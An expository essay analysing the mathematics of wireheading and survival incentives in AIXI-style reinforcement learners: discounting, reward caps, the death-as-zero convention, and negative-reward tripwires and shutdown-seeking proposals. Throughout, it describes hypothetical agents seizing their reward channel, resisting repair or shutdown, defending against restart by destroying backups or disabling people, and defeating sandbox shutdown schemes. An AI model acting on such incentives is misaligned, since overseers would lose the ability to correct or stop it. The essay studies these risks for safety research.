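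Heinisch takes up this result in discussing a version of AIXI that has a utility function instead of rewards. The function assigns one value to the whole history of actions and perceptions, and Heinisch sets no bound on it. According to Heinisch, expected utility still stays finite as long as the agent has finitely many possible perceptions. This depends on the agent looking only a finite number of steps ahead, as it does in Heinisch's formula. With 10 possible perceptions and 20 steps to go, there are 10^20 sequences of perceptions, and for any given policy one of them has the highest utility. The finite horizon, which Heinisch calls "a very problematic assumption", therefore bounds utility at any one moment.

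If the set of possible perceptions is infinite, expected utilities can diverge again. To prevent this, Heinisch proposes measuring utility in Levi-Civita numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities and which a computer can approximate. Survival would then also regain its value for an agent that writes infinity into its reward, because one infinite amount can be larger than another. If ω is an infinite Levi-Civita number and γ = 0.99, a reward of ω now and another in the next step are worth 1.99ω, which is more than ω.

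Infinite values can also make survival outweigh everything else. Heinisch mentions meeting someone who argued that his ideal utility function would assign infinite negative utility to every moment he was not alive, so that he would prefer life to any finite amount of suffering. An agent with this utility function would refuse every finite dose and would give up any finite reward to lower its chance of death by one in a billion, since a billionth of an infinite loss is still infinite.

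### A cap on the lifetime total

Designers can also limit the total reward an agent receives over its life. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define a measure of machine intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. They keep the scores finite by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a forum post, treats this limit as a way of discounting the future and questions whether it belongs in the measure.

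A per-step cap with discounting also limits the total return, but the limit on future return doesn't shrink as the agent collects reward. With a cap of 1 and γ = 0.99, the return can't exceed 100. After 459 steps at the cap, the agent has received 99% of the maximum return measured from the start. But it now discounts from the present step, so its maximum future return is again 100, and it would lose as much by dying as it would have at the start.

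Suppose an agent doesn't discount, but its total lifetime reward is capped at 100. If it receives 1 per step, it reaches the cap after 100 steps. Every future is then worth 0 to it, whether it survives or not, so if it is certain that it has reached the cap, it gains nothing by staying alive.

An agent whose total lifetime reward is capped at 100 would also accept a fatal dose. If there is no separate limit per step, it can write 100 into its reward channel at once, and no policy can do better than that. It then loses no reward by dying in the next step. If it discounts future reward, taking the 100 at once is better than spreading it out, because at γ = 0.99 the same 100 spread evenly over 100 steps is worth only 63.4. Under a per-step cap, an agent already receiving the maximum reward at each step would refuse any dose that ends its life.

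Ring and Orseau's paper includes both kinds of cap. Their reinforcement learning agent can receive a reward of 1 in every step, but their goal-seeking agent can receive it only once, so it gains nothing by surviving after a success, real or faked. Ring and Orseau conclude that the goal-seeking agent, like the others that use the box, becomes a mere survival agent, but this can be true only until it has received its reward.

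The condition that the agent is certain of its success matters a great deal. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a fault kept its success from being recorded, and that it could fix this if it stayed alive. Survival is then worth up to 0.1% of the goal's value. Because the agent has nothing else left to gain, it might still put all its effort into protecting itself and checking its records. It would stop only if the effort reduced its reward.

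Legg and Hutter's limit is a condition on environments. It excludes any environment in which the agent could keep giving itself a reward of 1 forever, but it doesn't restrain an agent that is in one. To restrain an agent that controls its reward channel, the limit has to be part of the formula that adds up the rewards, so that any reward beyond it counts as 0. The running total also needs protection, because an agent that can reset it and collect the whole amount again has a reason to stay alive and keep doing so. In some designs the limit follows from how the reward works. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), for example, the agent earns reward by relieving its needs, so its total over an episode can't exceed the need it started with.

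### High caps and ordinary work

The height of a per-step cap makes a large difference to an agent that still does its job but might wirehead. In *AIXIjs*, for example, a wireheading demonstration relies on the self-given reward being far higher than anything the agent could earn by following the rules. The height doesn't affect an agent's choice between one dose at the cap and a stream of doses at the cap, because the values of both scale with the cap.

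Suppose that honest work pays r per step for ever and that stimulation pays the cap, M. An attempt to take over the reward channel has a probability q of failing, in which case the designers destroy the agent and it gets 0 from then on. The attempt is worth (1−q)M/(1−γ) and honest work is worth r/(1−γ), so the agent should try if

$$q < 1-\frac{r}{M}.$$

With r = 0.8 and a cap of 1, the agent accepts up to a 20% risk of destruction. With a cap of 10, it accepts up to 92%, and with a cap of 1,000, up to 99.92%. A high cap therefore makes an agent reckless about its survival while it is still working for its reward.

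Once the agent has succeeded in stimulating its own reward, the same high cap makes its safety matter far more than ordinary work. At γ = 0.99 and a cap of 1,000, its stream of stimulation is worth 100,000. Removing a one-off 0.1% risk of death is then worth 100, more than the 80 it could earn by doing honest work forever. With a cap of 1, removing the same risk is worth only 0.1, about an eighth of one step's honest reward.

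These results depend only on the ratio of r to M. If the designers multiply every reward by 1,000, the agent gets 800 for honest work and 1,000 for stimulation, while death stays at 0, so it still accepts a risk of up to 20%. (Adding a constant to every reward while death stays at 0 would change the comparison.) Dividing every reward by 1,000 to fit the range from 0 to 1 likewise makes the agent neither safer nor more dangerous. To make wireheading less attractive, the designers have to bring the reward for honest work closer to the cap. If the reward for work is 0.99 and the cap is 1, the agent will attempt to wirehead only if the risk of destruction is below 1%.

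## What discounting does

How much a wireheaded agent gains by lasting longer depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose the agent receives R in each step and then faces a hazard p, the probability that its stream of reward ends for good, and that death counts as 0. If the agent survives the step, it is back where it started, one step later. Its value V therefore satisfies V = R + γ(1−p)V, which gives

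$$V = \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

Without the hazard, the stream is worth R/(1−γ). Removing the hazard therefore brings a relative gain of

$$\frac{R/(1-\gamma)}{V} - 1 = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma}.$$

For a hazard of one in a thousand per step, the numbers are:

| γ | Value with the hazard | Value without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.91R | 10R | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 91R | 100R | 9.9% |
| 0.9999 | 909R | 10,000R | about tenfold (the value is 11 times as high) |

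The gain from safety is roughly the hazard multiplied by the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps and the agent has about a 10% chance of dying in that time, so safety raises its expected discounted reward by about 10%. At γ = 0.9999, the horizon is 10,000 steps but the agent can expect to survive only 1,000, so the risk of death removes most of the discounted reward it would otherwise expect.

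Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that an agent which discounts by γ gives every policy the same value as an agent which doesn't discount but has a 1−γ chance of dying in each step. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore plans as if it had a 1% chance of dying in each step, on top of any real danger. If it removes a real risk of 0.1% per step, the total falls from about 1.1% to 1%, and the agent can't lower it further because the remaining 1% comes from discounting.

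Discounting and a constant risk of termination agree on every policy only while the agent cannot change the risk. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, note that γ is the same in every state and after every action, so it may describe termination inaccurately when the agent's behaviour affects when termination happens. This applies to an agent that can defend itself. Suppose a machine's designers expect to scrap it with a probability of 1% per step. If they represent this by setting γ = 0.99, the agent sees no benefit in preventing it, because no action changes γ. If they instead set the termination probability p to 0.01 and leave out discounting, the agent's reward stream is still worth 100R, but preventing the scrapping would make it worth an infinite amount.

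### Free and costly protection

Protection costs no reward if the agent can go on stimulating itself meanwhile, as it can with Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The gain γp/(1−γ) is above zero whenever γ and p are, and any γ above 0 is then enough to make the agent protect itself. At γ = 0.5 and p = 0.001 the gain is only 0.1%, but a saturated agent has nothing better to do with its actions. Steep discounting therefore doesn't make it indifferent to survival. (An agent that estimates values from noisy experience might not notice a difference of 0.1%.)

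Discounting does change which dangers the agent deals with first. Suppose the agent can remove only one of two threats, a 1% chance of dying after the current step and a 50% chance of dying after the hundredth. Leaving the first reduces its expected return by 0.01γR/(1−γ), and leaving the second reduces it by 0.5γ¹⁰⁰R/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, these losses are 0.09R and 0.0001R, so the agent removes the small immediate threat. At γ = 0.99, they are 0.99R and 18.3R, so it removes the large distant one. Its choice switches at a γ of about 0.961.

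Protection is different if the agent has to stop stimulating itself to get it. Suppose it takes k steps without reward, during which the old hazard p still applies, and then removes the hazard completely. The agent has a (1−p)^k chance of surviving to finish, and it discounts the safe stream by γ^k. It should invest if

$$\frac{[\gamma(1-p)]^k R}{1-\gamma} > \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

With k = 10 and p = 0.01, the agent builds only if γ is above about 0.976. At γ = 0.97, building is worth 22.2R and carrying on is worth 25.2R. At γ = 0.98, building is worth 36.9R and carrying on is worth 33.6R. As long as death counts as 0, R cancels from the inequality, so raising the reward cap would not make the agent more careful.

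The same inequality gives the longest building project that the agent would accept:

| γ | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | none |
| 0.99 | 34 steps | 8 steps |
| 0.999 | 216 steps | 346 steps |
| 0.9999 | 454 steps | 2,178 steps |

At γ = 0.9, the agent won't give up one step of stimulation to become immortal. At γ = 0.9999 and p = 0.01, it will accept a project it has only about a 1% chance of living to complete. A larger hazard makes safety more valuable but also makes a long project more likely to fail. This is why the larger hazard justifies the longer project in the second row and the shorter one in the last two.

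Protection may also have a running cost, for example if the agent has to give up a fixed share c of every reward to maintain its defences. This is worthwhile if

$$c < \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma+\gamma p}.$$

To stay alive when p = 0.001, the agent would give up at most 0.9% of its reward at γ = 0.9, 9% at γ = 0.99 and 91% at γ = 0.9999. It would accept even the 91% loss because it could then collect the remaining reward for much longer.

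### No future, end dates and moving windows

If γ = 0, the agent values only the reward in the current step. Its value is R whatever the hazard, so it is indifferent even to protection that doesn't reduce its reward. This assumes that the reward arrives before the agent can die in that step. If death can come first, as in Wyeth and Hutter's risky environment, even this agent has a reason to protect itself against immediate danger.

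Designers can also give the agent a fixed end date, so that it values all rewards up to that date equally and ignores later ones. Episodic agents, which some safety proposals rely on, work in a similar way. With n steps left, a reward stream under hazard p is worth R(1−(1−p)^n)/p, and a safe one is worth nR. Protection that requires giving up no reward is still worth having until the last step. For the defence project with k = 10 unrewarded steps and p = 0.01, building is worthwhile only if at least 61 steps are left. With 60 left, building is worth 45.2R and carrying on is worth 45.3R, so from then on the agent won't start a new defence. Dewanto and Gallagher compare the general effect to basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is the best choice only in the final seconds.

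The window in Ring and Orseau's model has the same flat shape, but it moves along with the agent. If the window is 61 steps or longer, it always covers enough future steps to justify the same project, so the agent builds at once. With a shorter window, the agent never builds, however long it might last.

A moving window can also leave an agent with no reason to protect itself, even when doing so wouldn't reduce its reward. Suppose the designers will switch the agent off at step 1,000 unless it has spent 200 steps preparing, and preparing doesn't reduce its reward. An agent with a window of 100 steps is indifferent to this until about step 900, when it no longer has enough time to prepare. An agent with γ = 0.5 is far more short-sighted by most measures, but it prepares in time if it calculates exactly. At step 800, it multiplies the first reward it would lose by about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is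 still more than zero.

### Agents that change their plans

The moving window can also make the agent abandon its own plans. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a human example in *Time Consistent Discounting*. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. They have learned nothing new, but the relative weights of the two dates have changed because the first is now today.

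Lattimore and Hutter write $d_t^k$ for the weight that an agent gives at step k to a reward due at step t. They call a set of weights time-consistent if the agent's best policy, in any environment, is the same whichever earlier step's weights it uses. They prove that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d_t^k = \alpha_k d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \geq k.$$

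As time passes, the remaining weights may all be rescaled by the same factor, but their proportions must stay the same. Ordinary discounting meets this condition because a reward due in ten steps has γ times the weight of one due in nine, and that ratio stays the same as both get nearer. A fixed end date also meets it, since the weight of each date never changes. A moving window does not, because a reward just outside it has no weight at one step and full weight at the next.

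In their example of the harm this can do, an agent with a two-step window can collect a single reward of t/(t+1) at any step t. At step 1 it could take 1/2, but it waits because it could get 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 it waits again because it could get 3/4 at step 3. It keeps waiting forever and gets nothing. An agent that discounts by a constant γ picks a step at the start and collects the reward when it gets there.

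An inconsistent agent can put off its own protection in the same way. Suppose an agent gives the current reward full weight and a reward j steps away a weight of 0.5 × 0.99^j. It faces a 1% hazard at each step, which it can remove by spending ten steps building protection without reward. Once it starts building, it can't stop. Starting now is worth 40.9R, collecting one more reward and then starting is worth 41.1R, and never building is worth 25.6R. The agent therefore plans to start in the next step. When that step comes, the same values apply, so it delays again, and it keeps delaying until it dies.

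That agent wrongly assumes it will stick to its plan. Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that knows exactly how its weights will change and treats its later selves as other players in a game. In one of their examples, the agent can take an immediate reward worth 8 or continue towards one of two outcomes, worth 9 and 5 by its present weights. It predicts that its next self, whose weights will differ, will choose the outcome worth 5, so it takes the 8.

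In the building example, an agent that expects its later selves never to build should start now, since starting now is worth 40.9R and never building is worth 25.6R. If it expects its next self to start, it should wait. If it expects the next self to wait and the one after that to start, waiting is worth 40.8R, slightly less than starting now. So there are two stable patterns, one where the agent would start on any odd-numbered step and one where it would start on any even-numbered step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a stable pattern always exists under their assumptions. But they find the same odd-and-even ambiguity in their two-step example and take it as one more reason to use time-consistent weights.

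An agent that knows it tends to delay might also give up some reward to bind itself. Suppose the building materials will arrive only in the next step, and the agent expects its later selves to keep delaying forever. A device that forced the next self to start building would then be worth about 15.5R.

Lattimore and Hutter show that what an agent loses by changing its plans, measured by its original discount weights, is limited by how much the weights shift from one step to the next. Small inconsistencies, such as those from rounding γ or cutting off an ordinary discount at a sufficiently distant step, therefore do little harm.

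If the weights depend only on the delay, ordinary discounting by a constant γ is the only time-consistent choice, a result that Lattimore and Hutter credit to Robert Strotz (1955). If the weights may also depend on the date, many more choices are time-consistent. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) favourably discusses weights such as 1/(t(t+1)) for the reward at step t. With these weights, half of the remaining weight at step t lies within the next t steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Hutter compares this to people, who at age k usually don't plan more than about k years ahead.

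Such an agent can plan from the start to delay its protection. With the same 1% hazard and ten-step project, it does best to stimulate itself until step 50 and then build. It has about a 61% chance of surviving that long, and if it does, it starts building as planned. It could therefore look careless early on and become very careful later, without anyone having altered it.

Uncertainty about the hazard has a similar effect. Fedus and colleagues, following a 1998 analysis by Peter Sozou, consider an agent that doesn't know the hazard rate and gives higher rates exponentially less probability. If the average rate is κ, the probability of surviving for t steps is

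$$\frac{1}{1+\kappa t}.$$

A discount of this form is called hyperbolic. With κ = 0.01, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 9% of its weight, while a known hazard rate of 0.01 would leave it with less than 0.005%. The distant future keeps more weight under the hyperbolic discount because the hazard rate may turn out to be low.

Fedus and colleagues point out that hyperbolic discounting produces reversals like the one with the $100. An agent that is uncertain about its hazard rate can avoid them by updating its estimate as it survives. After surviving 900 steps, it should lower its estimate of the average rate from 0.01 to 0.001. Its weights on future rewards then keep their proportions, so it is time-consistent. The reversals appear when an agent restarts the same discount curve at every step and so ignores the evidence from its own survival.

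### Average reward

Some researchers avoid discounting by using the average reward per step over an endless future. If a constant hazard remains whatever the agent does, the agent will eventually die, and the finite stretch of reward before its death makes no difference to an infinite average. Every policy is then worth the death reward, here 0, so an agent that cares about its survival only because of its reward is indifferent between dying in the next step and lasting for a billion steps. Dewanto and Gallagher likewise point out that all policies have the same average reward in any task that ends in a permanent state of zero reward.

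An agent that maximises average reward behaves differently if it can remove the hazard entirely, because its average reward is then R multiplied by its probability of reaching safety. If the hazard is 1% per step and a perfect defence takes 1,000 steps to build, the agent has about a 0.004% chance of surviving to finish. Building therefore gives an average reward of about 0.00004R, and not building gives 0, so the agent builds. An agent with γ = 0.99 would build only if the defence took 34 steps or fewer.

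The defence needn't be perfect if the hazard shrinks quickly enough. If the agent halves the hazard at every step, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, it has a 98% chance of surviving for ever, and its average reward is 0.98R. If the hazard is instead 1% divided by the step number, the agent has an 87% chance of surviving a million steps. But these hazards have an infinite sum, so the agent will certainly die eventually, and its average reward is 0.

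This also means that a tiny change in behaviour can greatly change the average reward. Suppose an agent can die only by pressing a certain button. Its average reward is R if it never presses the button, but 0 if it presses it with a probability of one in a billion per step. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) warns of such jumps in general, because they can make it inefficient to improve a policy by small adjustments.

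Other criteria can break the ties. The next one that Dewanto and Gallagher describe amounts to comparing total rewards when every policy ends in a state of zero reward. A wireheaded agent's expected total is R/p, so it would again prefer a lower hazard. Blackwell optimality, a stricter criterion, requires a policy to be the best one for every γ from some critical value up to 1. In the choice between carrying on and building for ten steps, the critical value is the threshold of 0.976, and the Blackwell-optimal policy is to build. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that setting γ too close to 1 can bring the ties back, because computers work with limited precision.

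### Preparing for ever

Without discounting, an agent may also have no best time to stop preparing, because stopping one step later is always better. Wyeth and Hutter's growing prize of 1 − 1/t creates the same problem, since the prize is always larger after another step. The agent with the two-step window failed in a nearly identical situation because its preferences kept changing, whereas the preferences here stay fixed.

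To apply the example to defences, suppose that an agent builds them for t steps before it starts to stimulate itself, and that it then has a probability of 1 − 1/t of surviving for ever. Its average reward is (1 − 1/t)R, which is 0.99R after 100 steps of building and 0.999R after 1,000. Another step of building always raises the average slightly, because it makes survival more likely and no finite delay affects the average. But an agent that acts on this reasoning at every step builds for ever and never receives any reward.

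Hutter had described a similar problem in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. An agent there can earn l days of holiday by first working for √l consecutive days, and only the holidays bring reward. If it lives for 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and take the other 100 off. If it lives for 10,100 days, it should work for the first 100, because alternating between two days of work and four days off would give it only two thirds of its life as holiday. The best initial stretch of work grows without limit as the lifetime does, so an immortal agent never takes a day off. (Hutter calls the passage "Immortal agents are lazy", although this agent always works.) If the work is building defences and the holiday is undisturbed stimulation, the immortal agent again gives up all its reward for security.

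A limited horizon solves the problem. In the defence example, an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps should build for √m steps, or 100 if m = 10,000. An agent that discounts should build for about 1/√(1−γ) steps, or roughly 10 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.9999. In both cases the agent prepares for about the square root of its horizon. However, the horizon has to be chosen, and Legg and Hutter argue that for any effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

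A hazard that the agent can't remove could replace the discount, since it also makes distant rewards count for less. Lattimore and Hutter allow agents that don't discount, but only in environments where the expected reward still to come shrinks towards zero. A wireheaded agent under a constant hazard meets this condition. It stops meeting it if it makes itself perfectly safe and collects R for ever, and its total reward is then infinite.

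Endless preparation is a failure only if the agent has to put off stimulating itself while it prepares. An agent with Ring and Orseau's delusion box can do both at once, so it can keep strengthening its defences for as long as it survives without losing any stimulation.

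## What death is worth: the zero point of the reward scale

The calculations so far have assigned a reward of 0 to every step after death. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, this makes being dead as bad as the worst possible life. Designers could choose a different scale or give death a different value, but in AIXI the 0 is implicit. Martin and colleagues traced it to a technical feature of how AIXI makes predictions.

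### Death as missing probability

To predict its next percept, meaning an observation together with a reward, AIXI averages over programs, and some of these stop producing output at some point, for example because they get stuck in a loop. No algorithm can identify all of them in advance. AIXI has to keep them in the average, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. The mathematical name for such an incomplete assignment of probabilities is a semimeasure, and the missing part is the semimeasure loss:

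$$L = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid \text{history}, a)$$

Here ν(e | history, a) is the probability of percept e after the agent takes action a. If the only three possible percepts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the loss is 0.05.

When a semimeasure's probabilities for the next percept sum to 0.95, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 5% as the chance of death. In their model, an agent is a rule that chooses an action after each percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. They point out that semimeasures can represent any sequence of death probabilities, which makes the definition very general.

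Another way to model death is as a state that the agent can never leave, and in which it gets the same percept at every step whatever it does. This definition needs a death reward. Theorem 5 in the paper proves that the two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximises value, provided that the death reward is 0. To see why, take an environment with some semimeasure loss and add a new "death percept" with a reward of 0. Give it exactly the missing probability, and make it repeat for ever once it has occurred. The probabilities now add up to 1. The value of a policy from step t onwards is

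$$V = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k\sum_{e_{t:k}} r_k\,\nu(e_{t:k}), \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k,$$

where γₖ is the weight of the reward at step k and the inner sum covers every possible sequence of percepts up to that step. The death percept only adds terms in which the reward is 0, so every policy keeps its old value. The agent therefore behaves as if its death reward were 0, although that number appears nowhere in its program. It doesn't need a concept of death either.

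(The paper prints Γₜ as the sum of the weights from step 1 to step t, which appears to be a slip. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, sum from step t onwards, which makes V a weighted average of future rewards. The slip doesn't affect the theorems about which action is best, because Γₜ is the same for every policy.)

Martin and colleagues then consider an agent that knows exactly how its environment works. Certain death is worth 0, and they assume the agent always has at least one action whose value isn't 0, since otherwise it has no interesting decision to make. If no reward is ever negative, that action must be worth more than 0, so the agent avoids certain immediate death (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, any action that might leave the agent alive is worth less than 0, so the agent will kill itself if it has an action that makes death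 certain (Theorem 8).

Theorem 7 applies only when death is certain. An agent with positive rewards may still risk death. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a reward above 3 is enough to justify a 50% chance of death at every step.

### Shifting the scale

In a world where the reward stream never ends, adding a constant C to every reward adds C/(1−γ) to the return of every policy. The best policy stays the best. If the stream ends after T steps and death stays at 0, the shift adds

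$$C\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma},$$

which is larger for a longer life. Raising all the rewards therefore favours policies that keep the agent alive, and lowering them favours policies that end its life sooner.

An agent with γ = 0.99 might have to choose between 0.5 per step for ever and 0.9 per step for 50 steps followed by death, which gives 0 per step. The long life is worth 50 and the short one 35.5, so the agent chooses the long life. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward it receives while alive, the long life is worth −50 and the short one about −4, so it chooses to die after 50 steps. If they also subtract 1 from the death reward, the short life is worth −64.5 and the agent chooses the long one again.

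What matters is how far the agent's reward lies above the death reward. Let d be the death reward per step. Adding it to the earlier formula for a reward stream R under a hazard p shows that staying alive is worth

$$\frac{R-d}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

more than being dead. For a wireheaded agent, R is the top of the scale. The next table gives the value of removing a hazard of 0.1% per step at γ = 0.99 if the death reward stays at 0:

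| Reward range | Saturated reward | Gain from removing the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 18.0 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 9.0 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 to −1 | −1 | −9.0 |

These four agents could have identical goals in a world without death, but when death is possible, one values its safety twice as much as the standard agent does, one places no value on it, and one prefers to keep the hazard.

Trained agents can show the same effect because their software often uses an unexamined default reward of 0 after an episode ends. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied agents that learn by imitating an expert. A second network is trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent is rewarded for behaviour that the network classifies as the expert's. One common reward formula is always positive, and another is always negative. The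 positive formula gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode whether or not it is imitating the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated this with an untrained second network that gave the same positive reward for everything. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations.

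The same formula failed completely on tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, even with 600 demonstrations, because finishing meant giving up further reward. Negative rewards have the opposite effect and lead agents to end the episode early. The remedy was to let the agent learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of fixing that reward at 0. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two problems survival bias and termination bias, and argues that the remedy doesn't handle tasks that can end in several ways when only some of them count as success.

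A shift can also come from the learning algorithm. Some algorithms subtract the average reward from each reward because this speeds up learning in tasks that never end. If a designer used such an algorithm in a task that can end, and left the value of the end at 0, a saturated agent's average reward would equal each reward it received. Each reward would then be 0 after the subtraction, and the agent would be indifferent to death.

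### Wireheading on a negative scale

Martin and colleagues give the range from −1 to 0 as their example of a scale on which death is the best outcome. They introduce Theorem 8 as covering "non-positive" rewards, which would include 0, but the theorem and its proof require every reward to be strictly negative. The difference matters little for most agents, because a reward of exactly 0 in every step would be hard to earn. But a wireheading agent can write 0 into its reward channel at every step. Its reward stream is then worth 0, the same as death, so the agent is indifferent between the two and Theorem 8 does not apply.

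Small practical differences would break the tie between wireheading and death. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance per step that the designers repair the reward channel, take away the agent's means of killing itself, and put it back to work at −0.5 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, wireheading is then worth −4.5, so the agent would rather die while it can. But if dying takes ten steps in which the agent can't stimulate itself and gets −0.5 per step, dying is worth at most −4.8, so the agent keeps wireheading.

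An agent that is still working has a similar choice. If it can take over its reward channel in 10 steps but needs 20 to find a way to die, it loses 4.8 units of reward by wireheading and 9.1 by dying. It will wirehead, because it reaches a reward of 0 sooner that way.

Once an agent with rewards from −1 to 0 has wireheaded, it has a reason to resist repair, which would bring back the negative rewards, but no reason to resist being switched off. A wireheaded agent on the standard scale would resist both. For the designers, the most useful property of the −1 to 0 range may be that they could still turn the agent off.

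Designers could try to get the same result on the standard scale by choosing the death reward directly, but an agent doing its intended work receives less reward than a wireheaded one. Suppose work gives a reward of 0.8, stimulation gives 1 and death gives d. The working agent has an incentive to survive only if d is below 0.8, and the wireheaded agent then has a stronger one because its reward is further above d. If d is between 0.8 and 1, the working agent has an incentive to die and the wireheaded agent has an incentive to survive, which is presumably the reverse of what the designers want.

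Making death worse has mixed effects too. If a failed attempt to wirehead leads to destruction, the agent should attempt it when the probability of failure is below

$$\frac{M-r}{M-d},$$

where M is the cap and r is the reward for work. With M = 1 and r = 0.8, the agent accepts a risk of 20% if d = 0 but only 2% if d = −9. A harsh death reward therefore deters attempts. But if an attempt succeeds, the agent is 10 above its death reward instead of 1, and its safety is worth ten times as much to it.

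### The tripwire

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, a mechanism that shuts an AI system down when it shows signs of becoming dangerous. Designers usually have to specify those signs, and a sufficiently intelligent system might find a way around the specification. An agent with negative rewards needs no such specification, because it will try to destroy itself once it is competent enough to do so, and therefore won't go on improving itself towards superintelligence. Martin and colleagues add that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, so its designers would have to give it a relatively safe way to die.

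*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) repeats the proposal with rewards from −1 to 0. In that range, wireheading can disable the tripwire, because an agent clever enough to destroy itself may well be clever enough to take over its reward channel. If it does that first, it has no further reason to die. It would keep running, with whatever abilities it has, and defend its reward channel against repair.

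Moving the top of the scale below 0 fixes this in theory. With rewards from −2 to −1, a wireheaded agent can get at most −1 per step, which is worth −100 at γ = 0.99, so death, worth 0, is better by 100. But as with a cap on the lifetime total, the limit has to be part of the calculation that adds up the rewards, or the agent could write a 0 or a positive number into its reward channel. The designers would also need to keep the agent from altering that calculation.

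Another problem is that the agent has an incentive to die from the start, whether or not it is dangerous. A cleaning robot with negative rewards would drive down the stairs as soon as it learned that this would end its reward stream. The tripwire is useful only if the agent cannot bring about its own death until it becomes dangerous.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) suggests that designers who worry about hacking could lock a shutdown button in a safe that opens only with a cryptographic code. An agent that can't break the code would do useful work, perhaps in exchange for access to the button, and one that can break it would shut itself down. For an agent that must not go online, designers could put the shutdown instructions on a website.

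To train such an agent, Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving it a large reward for pressing the shutdown button. They note that the agent may come to value the press itself and disable the button so that it can press it without being shut down, which would be close to wireheading. They mention negative rewards as a possible solution, citing Martin and colleagues. Negative rewards remove the reward for pressing, but if the scale goes up to 0, the agent can escape them by tampering with its reward instead of shutting down.

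*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a similar idea in more detail. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments), with a shutdown button between them. The designers make the inner sandbox weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI escape it, and the outer one as strong as possible. The AI's main goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal, if it can't achieve that, is to be helpful.

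Conitzer also sketches a proof that this would prevent dangerous AI. It assumes that for every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level at which:

- the AI can get out of the inner sandbox,
- the designers will test an AI between the two levels before they try anything stronger,
- that AI will immediately get out and press the button, and
- the designers will then stop building stronger AI.

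The conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, and Conitzer presents the exercise mainly to show how strong they are. If the designers implement the goal through rewards from −1 to 0, wireheading can make the third assumption fail, because an AI that can set its reward to 0 inside the inner sandbox does not need the button. The designers could add control over the reward channel to the worrying abilities that open the inner sandbox, but the AI would still have no reason to prefer the button to stimulating its own reward.

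Other failures are possible even if the AI wants to shut down. Conitzer worries that it might destroy much else along with itself, or first create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. People might also respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the AI can do real harm before it reaches the button. Goldstein and Robinson are less worried about the AI taking extreme precautions. An AI that has made a thousand paperclips can keep checking that it has, but an AI that has shut down can't check anything, so it has to take any precautions beforehand.

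Those precautions could still be extensive if someone might switch the agent back on. Suppose an agent gets −0.5 per step at γ = 0.99, and its designers will restart it 100 steps after it is switched off. If it counts the rewards after the restart as its own, being switched off is worth −18.3, while staying off permanently is worth 0. It would then have a strong reason to prevent the restart, for example by destroying its backups or disabling the people who could use them.

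### What a survivor learns

All this assumes that the agent knows how likely it is to die. AIXI has to learn this, and it can only learn from histories in which it survived. Martin and colleagues compare its belief in the true, risky environment with its belief in a safe version. The safe version normalises the percept probabilities, scaling them up in proportion so that they sum to 1. If two percepts have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, leaving a 0.1 chance of death, the safe version gives them 2/3 and 1/3.

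Every percept is at least as probable in the safe environment as in the risky one, so no percept can count as evidence for the risky one. By Theorem 10, the ratio of AIXI's belief in the risky environment to its belief in the safe one never rises. Each time AIXI survives a step with a probability p of death, the ratio is multiplied by 1 − p, so AIXI becomes more confident that it is in the safe environment. Its own death would be evidence for the risky environment, but AIXI can't learn from that.

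If an agent considers only these two hypotheses, starts with equal belief in each, and would face a 1% chance of dying at each step in the risky environment, its belief that it is in the risky environment falls to 27% after surviving 100 steps and to 0.7% after 500. This inference is sound, because if half of all such agents were in safe environments, more than 99% of those still running after 500 steps would be in safe environments. But an agent in the risky environment that survives as long reaches the same conclusion, and it still has a 1% chance of dying in the next step.

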